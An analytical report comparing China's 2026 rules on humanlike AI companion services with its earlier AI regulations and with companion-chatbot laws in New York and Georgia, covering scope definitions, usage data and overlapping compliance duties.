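# China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI companions, compared with its earlier AI rules and with companion-chatbot laws abroad

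## AI companions and the laws compared here

An AI companion is a chatbot built or used to maintain a continuing personal or emotional relationship. It usually has a persona, with a name, a character and a way of speaking. It also stores and draws on earlier conversations, so a user who mentioned an exam on Monday may get a question about it on Thursday. China's first rules written for such services, the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services (the 2026 Measures), took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to "anthropomorphic interaction services", meaning AI that imitates a person's character, thinking and way of speaking to offer continuing emotional interaction. The US states of New York and Georgia also have companion-chatbot laws. Comparing the three shows where China's approach differs and whether other governments are likely to copy it.

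### What companions are and who uses them

Some companions are dedicated apps. The Shanghai startup MiniMax runs Xingye for Chinese users and a global version called Talkie, and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, runs Maoxiang. Other companions are personas that users write inside a general-purpose assistant. China's two largest assistants, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, both withdrew this feature in July 2026. Some users had modelled their personas on dead relatives or partners and trained them over years to speak in that person's voice, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* (2026).

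CCID's *人工智能终端落地加速，情感陪伴产品点亮新赛道* (2025), a briefing from a research institute under China's industry ministry, counts plush toys and other dolls with a built-in model as AI companions, alongside apps. It sorts products by purpose into everyday emotional conversation, role-play in an open-ended story, and something close to counselling.

Some users of AI companions are single, and others have partners. The Star's *Women are falling in love with AI. It's a problem for Beijing* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, opens with Phoebe Zhang, a 21-year-old psychology student in southern China who has never been on a date with a human being. She spends at least an hour a day talking to two AI boyfriends, one a rebel and the other a military commander. China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026) opens with a 27-year-old who loses her temper after someone bumps into her on the subway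 and contacts neither a friend nor her boyfriend.

It is harder to say what counts as a companion among the oldest and youngest users. Beijing Review's *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026) describes Chen Xiulan, a retired teacher of 78 who has talked to her smart speaker every day for two years. Her questions, about the weather and what to wear, are not intimate, but she thanks it for the answers. *“AI带娃”靠谱吗?* (帅, 马 and colleagues, 2025), a report for the state broadcaster CCTV, describes a more worrying case. After about three months of chatting with an AI app, a four-year-old no longer wanted to go to kindergarten because the AI was more fun than the other children. His mother deleted the app.

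The number of such people is hard to estimate. Market estimates for China in 2025 differ by a factor of about thirteen. Just Security cites an industry figure of 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) for the "intelligent companion market". It also cites a forecast from the newspaper China Youth Daily of more than 120 billion yuan by 2027, with people aged 18 to 24 making up about 65 percent of users. But 栾's *AI陪伴的“热”与“惑”* gives the same 50 billion yuan as a forecast for the whole "companion economy", which seems to include paid human company such as chatting, care and travel. The two figures may well be the same estimate, relabeled as it was repeated.

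The market-research vendor 观研天下 (2025) puts the market for AI emotional companionship alone at 3.87 billion yuan in 2025, up from 1.21 billion the year before. It forecasts 59.5 billion by 2028, which would take growth of nearly 150 percent every year. Even the 2025 figure, which comes to more than $500 million, is hard to reconcile with a forecast the same vendor quotes from the data firm Appfigures, that companion apps would earn a little over $120 million worldwide that year. Presumably the two count different things, so a figure for the size of this market is unclear without a definition of what it covers.

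User counts are firmer but measure something different. Doubao had roughly 345 million monthly users in March 2026 and Qwen around 166 million, according to Just Security, but most of them were presumably not talking to a persona. Xingye and Talkie together had more than 147 million users as of September 2025, according to MiniMax's stock-exchange filings, a total that includes users outside China. Monthly downloads of Xingye and Maoxiang had fallen about 95 percent from their 2025 peak by the time of the New York Times story, which cites the data firm Sensor Tower.

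That may be a fad ending, but Hong Shen, who studies AI users in China and the United States at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests another explanation in the same article: some people found they could have more personal conversations with general-purpose tools. If Shen is right, some of the companionship has moved to products not sold as companions, and a law that covers only companion apps would miss it.

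The most quoted evidence on children comes from a China Youth and Children Research Center survey of more than 8,500 primary and secondary pupils in seven regions, conducted between June and August 2025. *Large number of Chinese students using AI tools, nationwide survey finds* (Zou, 2026) gives the fullest account. The reported questions concern AI in general, not companions. More than 60 percent of the pupils had used AI. Zou also reports that 71 percent of respondents use it for homework and over 35 percent chat with it or share their feelings with it. The 71 percent can't be a share of all pupils if only sixty-odd percent have ever used AI, so both figures are probably shares of the pupils who had. If so, a little over a fifth of all the children surveyed chat with AI or confide in it.

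On dependence, the pupils responded to several statements:

- 46.4 percent preferred AI to a human being as someone to turn to when they were upset.
- 20.5 percent wanted to rely on AI for thinking instead of using their own minds.
- 21 percent reported anxiety from using AI too much.
- More than 20 percent leaned towards only chatting with AI and not wanting to talk with real people, an item that appears in the CCTV report but not in Zou's.

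Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), which the state news agency published on the day the Measures took effect, repeats the last of these figures as grounds for concern. That figure is less than half the 46.4 percent, probably because of the wording, since turning to a machine on a bad day is a much smaller admission than preferring one to people. Neither figure shows how many children have an AI companion, or whether those who prefer AI were already lonely. The survey does support the more modest claim that many Chinese children use ordinary AI tools for comfort. Most families have no rules about it, and CCTV puts the share that had set any at just over 30 percent.

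### What led American states to legislate

In the United States, the pressure came from the deaths of teenagers. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to an invented character on its app, killed himself. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had played a part in his suicide. 辛, 沈 and colleagues (2026), in *我们还是理性人吗？*, a Fudan University report on how American states govern AI companions, treat Garcia v. Character.AI and Raine v. OpenAI as the two landmark cases. In both, they see predatory humanlike design, weak protection by age, and safety monitoring that did not work. The Raine lawsuit can't have influenced New York's provisions, which the governor signed in May 2025, three months before the family sued. Georgia acted after both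 suits, and the Georgia Senate's *Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte Applauds Signing of SB 540* (2026) cites testimony that bereaved mothers gave to a US Senate subcommittee and a finding that 72 percent of teenagers have used AI companions. That figure very likely comes from the survey behind Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), which covered Americans aged 13 to 17 and, unlike the Chinese survey, asked about companions specifically.

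People can come to confide in a product that its maker did not design for that purpose. This difficulty arose early in the American debate, because the Raine case concerns a general assistant rather than a companion app, and it also appears in the Chinese download figures.

### The three laws

New York legislated first. Its companion provisions are a small part of S3008C, a bill implementing the state budget, and took effect in November 2025. They deal mainly with users who express suicidal thoughts and with reminding people that they are talking to a computer. California passed SB 243 later in 2025. The Fudan researchers, who are from a Shanghai think tank, credit these two states with starting substantive regulation of humanlike AI worldwide, ahead of China.

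China's text began as a draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published on 27 December 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025) invited comments by email or post until 25 January 2026. The final version followed on 10 April 2026 as Order No. 21, and the CAC now had four co-issuers:

- the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy
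- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police
- the State Administration for Market Regulation, which handles consumer protection and competition

All five appear at the head of the order in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by a Japanese law firm. The Measures took effect on 15 July 2026, less than seven months after the CAC published the first draft. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), on a Chinese government website, confirms the effective date. New York's provisions were already in force when the draft was published, so the Chinese rules did not influence them.

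Beijing's motives are partly a matter of interpretation. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reports the reasons a CAC official gave in April: possible harm to minors, threats to information security, risks to health and safety, and deeper ethical problems. The New York Times story adds a motive the official did not mention. The birthrate is at its lowest in more than 75 years, and the Communist Party wants young women to marry and have children, a goal that AI boyfriends do not help. This motive is plausible as background, but the link rests on the reporter's and Shen's reading of the politics, and the stated reasons are enough to explain a rule of this kind.

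Georgia's law, SB 540, is the newest of those compared here and does not take effect until 1 July 2027. The state senate's majority leader announced on 15 May 2026 that Governor Brian Kemp had signed it. Its stated purpose is to protect minors who use conversational AI, whereas the Chinese Measures contain duties towards users of every age.

### A departmental rule and the agency behind it

The two American laws are statutes, passed by elected legislatures and signed by governors. The 2026 Measures are departmental rules, a lower rank of legislation. In China, the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws, the equivalent of statutes. The State Council, the central government's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank below laws. Ministries and agencies issue departmental rules, which rank below both.

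A Chinese departmental rule binds companies nationwide, unlike a New York or Georgia statute. Agencies can issue and amend it without a vote in the legislature, but it must be based on a higher law and can set only modest fines of its own. In cases against agencies, Chinese courts are bound by laws and administrative regulations but treat departmental rules as a reference, which gives them more discretion over those rules.

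The Measures open with a list of the laws they are based on. The December draft named eight laws and regulations. The final text names four, on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and the protection of minors online, without limiting the list to them. *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (贾 and 龙, 2026), a commentary on the draft from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, explains that China has no statute written specifically for AI, so a regulator that wants to govern companions has to base its authority on laws made for other purposes. It also cites media reports that extreme incidents involving humanlike services had made the government more anxious to act, which suggests that the Chinese and American rules arose in fairly similar ways.

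The Measures have a start date but no end date, so the word "interim" in their title does not mean they are due to lapse.

The CAC is one of the five signatories, and Article 4 of the Measures also makes it responsible for planning and coordinating supervision of these services nationwide. Its local offices do the same in their own areas. Other departments, including the press and publication authority, which did not sign the order, act within their usual remits. The CAC has a standing that ordinary regulators lack because it also serves as the office of the Communist Party's commission on cyberspace affairs. It led the writing of China's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, AI-made media and generative AI, which companies offering companions in China must also follow.

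## China's earlier AI rules and how they stack

China still has no general AI law. 贾 and 龙 noted the gap in January 2026, and accounts published since then show nothing filling it. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an April overview from the same law firm, covers seven instruments that together make up the country's AI rules. None is a statute; six are departmental rules or lower-ranking documents, and one is still a draft. Each deals with one kind of application or risk.

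The 2026 Measures are one of the seven, and they leave the older rules in place. A company offering AI companions must still file its algorithm under rules from 2022, label content and verify identities under rules from January 2023, and follow rules from August 2023 on training data, content moderation and complaints. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes how these duties are divided among the rules.

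### Recommendation algorithms, March 2022

The oldest of these rules are provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022. They mainly targeted the software that decides which video, product or news story a user sees next. But in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), an English translation from a Stanford University project, Article 2 lists "generative or synthetic–type" algorithms first among the covered technologies, before personalised recommendation, ranking, search and dispatching. The provisions therefore cover a chatbot's model, even though their title mentions only recommendation.

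The main new duty was algorithm filing, or registering an algorithm's purpose and workings with the CAC. It applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", roughly those that can shape what many people think or move them to act. Within 10 working days of starting the service, the provider must submit its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the algorithm type, a self-assessment report and the text it intends to publish (Article 24). The authorities then have 30 working days to check that the papers are complete and issue a filing number (Article 25), which the provider must display in its app or on its website (Article 26). The same services also need a safety assessment (Article 27).

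Formally, this is a register rather than a licence, because Article 25 requires officials to accept any filing with complete documents. In *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, published in a university social-science journal, 刘 (2025) argues that the legal nature of filing is disputed, that it is unclear how much a company must submit, and that there is no proper mechanism for making the information public. If this is right, filing helps the CAC know who runs which service but gives ordinary users very little information.

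The 2022 provisions also contain China's first algorithm clauses on addiction. Article 8 forbids algorithmic models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, whatever the user's age. Article 18 forbids using recommendation services to get minors addicted to the internet. Neither article defines addiction. Authorities can warn a company that breaches Article 8 and, if it refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious, fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). For breaches of Article 18, the provisions set no fine and refer to other laws.

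These provisions leave out much of what matters in a companion. They do not require providers to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and they do not regulate whose voice the machine may use. Their rules on AI-made content go no further than Article 9, which requires a provider that finds unlabelled synthetic material to label it before passing it on.

### Deep synthesis, January 2023

"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulatory term for using AI to make or alter text, sound, images, video and virtual scenes, including deepfakes. Three agencies, including the CAC, issued the deep synthesis provisions, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), on 25 November 2022. The provisions took effect on 10 January 2023. Article 23 lists question-and-answer dialogue, text-to-speech and voice conversion among the covered technologies, so a talking companion is clearly within scope.

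The labeling rules are the best-known part. Article 17 requires providers to put a conspicuous label on content that could confuse or mislead the public. Its list of such content starts with dialogue that simulates a person, followed by synthetic and imitated voices. Article 16 requires all generated content to carry a technical mark that does not interfere with use. Article 18 forbids anyone to remove, alter or hide the labels or marks.

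Article 9 requires providers to verify users' identities by phone number, identity card number or the state's online identity service, and bars them from letting unverified users publish information. The aim is to trace people who spread fakes. For a companion, establishing the user's age matters far more, but these checks do that only incidentally, if at all.

Article 14 deals with cloned faces and voices. A company that offers a tool for editing them must prompt its users to inform the person concerned and get that person's separate consent, but the article does not require the company to check that they do. 解, 任 and 周 advise companies to add a separate consent pop-up, which would at least leave a record. Article 15 requires a safety assessment for any tool that generates or edits faces or voices, even if the service is too small or too private to sway public opinion.

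The provisions also place duties on companies other than the provider. Article 19 extends algorithm filing to "technical supporters", the firms that supply deep synthesis technology to others. Article 13 requires app stores to check an app's safety assessment and filing, and to refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules.

The deep synthesis provisions have no addiction clause. They are aimed at deception, especially of people who come across a fake without knowing it, so they offer little to someone who has talked for months to a character they know is artificial.

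### Generative AI, August 2023

The next layer of rules, the *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the measures, which apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. Article 2 exempts companies and laboratories that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

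These measures cover how a company makes its model as well as what the model produces. Article 7 requires training data from lawful sources, respect for intellectual property, consent or another legal ground for using personal information, and steps to make the data more accurate and diverse. Article 8 sets requirements for the people who label that data. Article 9 makes the provider legally responsible for the model's output as a content producer. Article 4 lists what the model must not produce, including violence, pornography, false information and incitement to subvert state power. It also forbids harming other people's physical or mental health or infringing their rights to their image, reputation or privacy. If illegal content appears, Article 14 requires the provider to stop it, correct the model, for instance by further training, and report the matter.

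Article 17 requires a safety assessment and algorithm filing from services with influence over public opinion, and refers to the 2022 provisions for the filing. 解, 任 and 周 describe an additional step in practice that the article doesn't mention, a filing or registration of the generative AI service itself.

The important clause for companions is Article 10, which requires providers to take effective measures to prevent minors from relying too heavily on generative AI or becoming addicted to it. In the Carnegie Endowment article *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) call this vague and say that neither details nor enforcement followed. For political content, by contrast, TC260, the technical standards group that works with the CAC, published a document within months on how to test training data and outputs for illegal material.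 Companies therefore had a way to show that a model was politically safe, but no comparable test for whether a 14-year-old was using it too much. The penalties were also weak, because Article 21 sets no fine of its own. Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can only warn, criticise publicly, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

Article 10 did not cover dependent adults or harm that builds up over a long relationship in which every message is lawful. In *China's new AI rules*, a lawyer's analysis, Zhao (2026) finds that the earlier rules focused on content safety, algorithms and data, and gave only limited guidance on humanlike interaction.

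### Labels in detail, September 2025

The labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, specify how to meet the 2023 labelling duty. Content must carry a visible or audible label identifying it as AI-made. The file's metadata must also contain a hidden label with the provider's name or code and a number for the piece of content. According to 解, 任 and 周, a platform reviewing an app must check whether it generates content and whether its labels are complete.

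In 2023, companies waited months for the testing document. The technical standard for the labelling rule was ready on the day the rule took effect, which Singer and Sheehan present as a change in method. The labelling rule also seems to be enforced. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (October 2026) lists labelling requirements among the reasons for tougher enforcement this year.

It is less clear how useful a label is to the user of a companion. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), another Han Kun commentary, argues that people who clearly know they are talking to a machine are much less likely to become emotionally dependent. It offers no evidence for this, and the claim fits poorly with the student who keeps two AI boyfriends and presumably knows they are machines. A label is probably more useful to strangers who later receive a clip.

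### Ethics review and virtual humans, 2026

Two further texts appeared in the same weeks as the final version of the 2026 Measures. In one, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies, including the CAC, set out trial measures on AI ethics review. Latham & Watkins say these took effect on 20 March 2026, while 段 and colleagues say 2 April. Zhao counts AI ethics among three developments of July 2026.

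The earliest date, 20 March, is correct. Article 37 puts the measures into force on the day of issue, and the text in *清风物语* (2026), a bulletin from an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gives that day as 20 March. GMT8 Press' *Ethics requirements should be integrated throughout the entire process* (2026) explains the confusion. The ministries signed the notice on 20 March but made it public on 2 April, so companies learned of the measures about two weeks after they took effect. If Zhao means these measures, July is wrong.

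The ethics review rules cover research and development that may put human dignity, health or public order at risk. Article 9 requires a company doing such work to set up an ethics committee, and Article 11 provides for outside service centres that can carry out reviews for others. At least five members must attend a review meeting (Article 14), and the committee normally has 30 days to decide (Article 16). Some projects then need a second review by outside experts. The list of such projects includes human-machine systems that strongly influence behaviour, emotions or health, and 段 and colleagues think humanlike AI may well fall under one of the list's headings.

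Article 7 of the 2022 provisions and Article 7 of the deep synthesis provisions had already required companies to have a system for ethics review, without specifying what that involved. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that the ministry was starting ethics review trials in selected provinces, and named emotional dependence and algorithmic discrimination as growing risks.

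The other text is the CAC's draft on digital virtual humans, which are on-screen figures such as virtual presenters, AI actors and digital copies of celebrities. The CAC published it on 3 April 2026. *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (Tang, 2026) gives 6 May as the deadline for comments. *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) lists the draft as "processing consultation", the stage after comments close. No final version appears to have followed, so the draft is not yet binding.

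Of the two April texts, the 2026 Measures govern how an AI interacts with a person, while the virtual-human draft governs whose identity it takes on, according to 段 and colleagues. The draft would require separate consent before anyone uses a person's sensitive information to build a digital figure, and deletion of the figure if the person withdraws that consent. A notice containing the words "digital human" would have to stay on screen throughout. The draft also includes rules on authorising the use of a voice and on protecting the dead. Chang Tsi & Partners' *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) traces the draft to a run of cases in which people used AI to violate rights to name, image and reputation under the Civil Code.

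### Where the 2026 Measures refer back

The 2026 Measures reuse a lot from China's earlier rules. Article 26 requires providers to file their algorithms, and to update or cancel the filing, under the 2022 provisions, and adds a yearly check of the filed material. Article 18 requires providers to carry out their labelling duties for AI-made content, and adds a duty to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI and not a person. Article 25, on app stores, matches Article 13 of the deep synthesis provisions almost word for word, but covers humanlike services instead of deep synthesis apps.

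Article 26 leaves unclear which providers of humanlike services must file. The 2022 duty to file covers only services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and a companion that talks to one user at a time, in private, may well do neither. In City-Yuwa's translation, Article 26 says without qualification that providers of humanlike services shall file "in accordance with" the 2022 provisions. That could mean that every such provider must now file, so a cautious company would do so, but it could also mean that those already obliged to file must go on doing so. Latham & Watkins seem to read it the second way, since they advise companies that have to file under the 2022 provisions to consider updating their filings.

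The ban on inducing dependence has a longer and more uneven history. Article 8 of the 2022 provisions covered model design and protected everyone, but "addiction" there meant something like endless scrolling. *Reflection and regulation of intelligent recommendation algorithms in short video addiction* (Yang and Pan, 2025) still found unclear standards of responsibility for algorithms, too little legislation and fragmented supervision, and called for a legal definition of addiction, which suggests that Article 8 had not solved even that problem. The deep synthesis provisions left addiction out. Article 10 of the generative AI measures brought it back in August 2023 under the term "over-reliance", but protected only minors. In September 2025, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a document from the standards body, listed addiction to and dependence on humanlike AI products as a risk.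 The 2026 Measures then extended protection to users of all ages and explicitly covered emotional dependence.

Article 8 had covered generative algorithms since 2022, and Article 18 of the same provisions required a mode for minors, which 解, 任 and 周 describe as limiting types of content and time of use. Singer and Sheehan therefore overstate the novelty of the 2026 rules when they call them the first time China has applied its anti-addiction toolkit to AI systems. The 2026 rules are new in that they are written for emotional companions rather than mainly for feeds.

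### An app that speaks in a dead father's voice

Suppose a startup launches an app in August 2026. A 45-year-old woman uploads voice messages from her late father, and the app talks to her every evening in his voice and remembers what she says. The app shows no picture or avatar. The startup rents the voice-cloning model from a larger company.

All the layers of rules apply to the app, at least in part, because it generates audio for the public, clones a voice, uses a generative algorithm and imitates a person's character for ongoing emotional interaction. The table shows which text contains each requirement.

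| Demand on the app | Recommendation provisions (2022) | Deep synthesis provisions (January 2023) | Generative AI measures (August 2023) | Labelling measures (2025) | 2026 Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File the algorithm | Art. 24 | Art. 19 | Art. 17 | – | Art. 26 |
| Carry out a safety assessment | Art. 27 | Arts. 15, 20 | Art. 17 | – | Art. 22 |
| Label AI-made content | Art. 9 | Arts. 16, 17 | Art. 12 | Yes | Art. 18 |
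| Pass app-store checks | – | Art. 13 | – | Yes | Art. 25 |
| Manage training data | – | Art. 14 | Arts. 7, 8 | – | Art. 11 |
| Establish the user's identity or age | – | Art. 9 | – | – | Arts. 12, 14 |
| Seek consent for the cloned voice | – | Art. 14 | – | – | – |
| Prevent addiction or dependence | Arts. 8, 18 | – | Art. 10 (minors) | – | Arts. 8, 10 |
| Have a system for ethics review | Art. 7 | Art. 7 | – | – | Art. 9 |
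| Handle complaints | Art. 22 | Art. 12 | Art. 15 | – | Art. 21 |

Several of these rows overlap, so the startup has less to do than they suggest. Four texts mention algorithm filing, but three of them refer to the same 2022 procedure, so the startup files once. One complaints channel should satisfy all four complaints articles. The labeling rules also build on one another. The 2023 rule requires a label for a synthetic voice, the 2025 rule specifies what the label consists of, and the 2026 Measures also require a notice telling the user that she is talking to an AI.

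Safety assessments are the main duplicated requirement, though their triggers differ. Article 15 of the deep synthesis provisions applies because the tool clones voices, and Article 22 of the 2026 Measures applies because the startup is launching a humanlike service. The assessments under Article 27 of the 2022 provisions and Article 17 of the generative AI measures depend on influence over public opinion, which this app may not have. None of the four texts provides for a single report covering all the assessments. A sensible provincial office might accept one, but the startup has no written assurance of that.

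Article 24 of the 2022 provisions lets a company file up to 10 working days after its service starts, but app stores must check the filing when reviewing an app for listing. A startup that needs the app stores will therefore in effect have to file before launch. The shutdown rules are easier to reconcile. A startup that shuts down its service must tell users in advance under Article 20 of the 2026 Measures and cancel its filing within 20 working days under the 2022 provisions.

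The project would also need an ethics review by the committee, or by a service centre in its place, and outside experts might then have to review it too. Under Article 26 of the ethics measures, a company can skip the expert review, but not the first one, if another filing or approval procedure already makes ethics a condition. 段 and colleagues suggest that a company that has completed its assessment and filing under the 2026 Measures could qualify, provided that the filing process includes ethical requirements. The process may not include them, because the only condition the 2022 provisions state for accepting a filing is that the papers are complete.

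The hardest question is the father's consent. Article 14 of the deep synthesis provisions requires the app to prompt the daughter to inform the person whose voice she is using and get his separate consent. He is dead, and the article names nobody who could consent for him. The 2026 Measures have no rule on the consent of the person imitated. The virtual-human draft deals with the dead, but *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议* (黄, 2026), a note for retailers, reports that it defines a virtual human as a figure that simulates human appearance, which seems to exclude an app with only a voice. If the startup added a moving portrait of the father, the draft would cover the app once it became law. Courts may settle some of this first, since Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reported new judicial rules in September.

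The answer depends on the user's age. If the daughter were 16, the app would be illegal for her, because Article 14 of the 2026 Measures forbids virtual relatives for minors. If she were 70, she could use it, but only because the final text dropped a ban in the December 2025 draft. That draft, as Singer and Sheehan describe, forbade services to imitate the relatives of elderly users. The final text instead requires that older users get guidance on healthy use, clear risk warnings and prompt help.

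### For and against one application at a time

The best argument for China's method is that different uses of AI cause different kinds of harm. A forged video harms the person in it and those who believe it, whereas a companion may harm a user who knows it is an AI. A Chinese legal article translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues for regulating algorithms separately according to the type and severity of the harm they cause. 段 and colleagues defend the split between companions, virtual humans and robots on similar grounds. A robot can physically injure someone in a way that a voice on a phone can't, while plain text or voice may hold a lonely person's feelings more strongly than a robot does.

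Speed is another advantage. The CAC could respond to companions within months because filing, labelling and app-store checks already existed and the new rules only had to refer to them. It can also leave details to technical standards, which are easier to revise. TC260 called for contributions to a standard on humanlike AI while the Measures were still a draft. Singer and Sheehan see promise in relying on standards, but they also think it could fail by combining vague regulations with overly prescriptive compliance demands beneath them.

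The criticism that duties overlap is partly fair. Singer and Sheehan judge that Chinese AI companies carry perhaps the heaviest compliance burden in the world, though they add that procedures have tended to become simpler over three years. In the example, most of the repetition is on paper, and only the safety assessments clearly risk multiplying the work. That is a nuisance for a large company, but it could decide whether a startup with ten employees releases its product at all. 段 and colleagues advise firms to start with what their product does, because checking it against one regulation after another leads to mistakes.

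Gaps between the layers seem to merit more concern than the overlaps. One gap is the missing rule on a dead person's consent. Another is the unclear position of the company that rents out the voice model. The deep synthesis provisions regulate it as a technical supporter and require it to file. The generative AI measures count a firm that supplies its model through a programming interface as a provider (Article 22). The 2026 Measures mention only the provider of the humanlike service and do not say whether that includes anyone further up the chain. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026), an article on the final text in a university social-science journal, criticises this uncertainty about who is regulated. It recommends separating the duties of direct and indirect providers and tightening the definition of the service itself. A general AI law could settle who is regulated for every application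 by defining the parties in one place. The service would still be hard to define, because someone would have to decide which conversations count as emotional.

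## Which services each law covers

China, New York and Georgia all define a companion by the relationship it maintains with its user. The Chinese definition describes what a service offers and leaves companies and the CAC to work out which products fit. The two American definitions list three things a system must do to qualify, followed by exceptions. This difference matters little for dedicated companion apps, but much more for general-purpose assistants, to which some users seem to have moved their more personal conversations.

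### China's Article 2

A service falls under the 2026 Measures if it has every element of Article 2. In City-Yuwa's translation, these are:

- It uses AI technology.
- A provider offers it to the public in mainland China.
- It imitates a natural person's character, way of thinking and style of communication.
- It offers emotional interaction.
- That interaction is continuing.

"Natural person" is the legal term for a human being, as opposed to a company, so an invented character counts as much as a copy of a real person. The imitation element excludes very little, because nearly every public chatbot imitates the way people think and talk, as Singer and Sheehan noted of the draft, which used almost the same words. It does exclude plain tools. *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, Geopolitechs' newsletter analysis of the draft, gives speech-to-text and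 image generation as examples.

Article 2 explains emotional interaction only by example, listing emotional care, companionship and support through text, images, sound, video or similar means. The product's form is therefore irrelevant, and a talking plush toy can qualify as easily as an app. It is less clear whether Article 2 covers virtual pets. Geopolitechs thought they would count if they offered ongoing, emotionally oriented interaction, but an AI kitten might comfort its owner every day without imitating a person's character.

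Whether the Measures cover a service depends mostly on the continuity of the interaction. 段 and colleagues call this the key distinction, since it excludes a single customer-service chat and includes long-term emotional companionship. But the Measures set no minimum number of days or sessions, and they do not say whether a service must remember earlier sessions. In English, Latham & Watkins write "ongoing", while Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) uses "continuous". The drafters can't have meant "continuous" in the literal sense of without a break, because that would exclude a companion that its user visits for an hour every evening.

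A service must be offered to the public to be covered, so Latham & Watkins expects services for internal use or for research and development to be excluded.

Article 2 ends with a list of services outside the Measures: customer service, knowledge question-answering, work assistants, learning and education, and scientific research. The list applies only where the service does not involve continuing emotional interaction, so it does not exempt whole industries. A homework app that keeps up an emotional relationship with a pupil, for example, can't rely on it. Services without continuing emotional interaction would fall outside the definition anyway, so the list reassures companies about ordinary uses but does not narrow the Measures' scope.

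A single function can also bring a larger product under the rules. Article 22 requires a safety assessment at launch and when a provider adds related features. Latham & Watkins takes this to include features added to existing services.

### From the draft to the final text

The December 2025 draft covered any product or service that imitated human traits and interacted emotionally with people. It did not include the word "continuing" or the list of excluded services. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) read the two criteria, imitation and emotional interaction, as joined by "and/or", so that either might be enough, and counted personalised virtual assistants and interactive chatbots among the services covered. The Chinese sentence more naturally describes one service that does both.

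The draft's scope was very wide even though it required both elements. Singer and Sheehan pointed out that most chatbots will interact emotionally if a user prompts them to. The draft also placed extra duties on "emotional companionship services", a term it left undefined, and they took this as a sign that the regulated category included more than companions. They still doubted that the CAC wanted to impose such strict demands on every chatbot in China, because of the cost to the country's AI industry.

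贾 and 龙 asked whether purely factual or popular-science conversations fell outside the draft. Geopolitechs said it was unclear whether the draft covered general chatbots or spoken-language tutors, and suggested that the answer would depend on the purpose of the interaction, the intention behind the design and the depth of the relationship.

The final text settles some of this. It excludes factual conversations unless they become part of a continuing emotional interaction. It also drops the separate group of "emotional companionship services" and instead lists companionship in Article 2 as an example of emotional interaction. That removes the clue in the draft that Singer and Sheehan relied on for the wide reading. It also means the duty to let users leave easily, which the draft placed only on companionship services, now applies to every covered service.

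Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* describes the scope as narrowed but clarified. The scope is narrower, but only partly clearer, because adding continuity as a criterion does little to settle whether the rules cover general assistants. An assistant that has a memory and is used by the same person every day for a year easily meets that criterion. It is still unclear whether its conversations are emotional enough, and the final text has little more on that than the draft did.

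### New York's three tests

New York's definition is in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, an online copy of the statute. An AI companion is a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user" by doing three things:

- retaining information on earlier interactions or sessions and on the user's preferences, so as to personalise the interaction and encourage further engagement
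- asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct response to the user
- sustaining an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user

The statute joins the three criteria with "and", so a system must meet all of them to be an AI companion. The simulated relationship can be intimate, romantic or platonic. The statute also defines algorithms that recognise emotion from text, voice, facial movement or gait, but a system can be an AI companion without using one.

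The test about unprompted questions is the hardest to apply. An app clearly meets it if it remembers a user's exam and opens a later conversation by asking whether she still feels anxious. If she writes that she failed and the app answers, "How are you coping?", a court could reasonably rule either way, because she raised the subject but did not ask for the question. Much of the emotional talk in a general assistant is presumably like this second example.

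New York's law excludes systems that a business uses solely for customer service or to give information about its own products and accounts. It also excludes systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and systems that a business uses solely for internal purposes or employee productivity.

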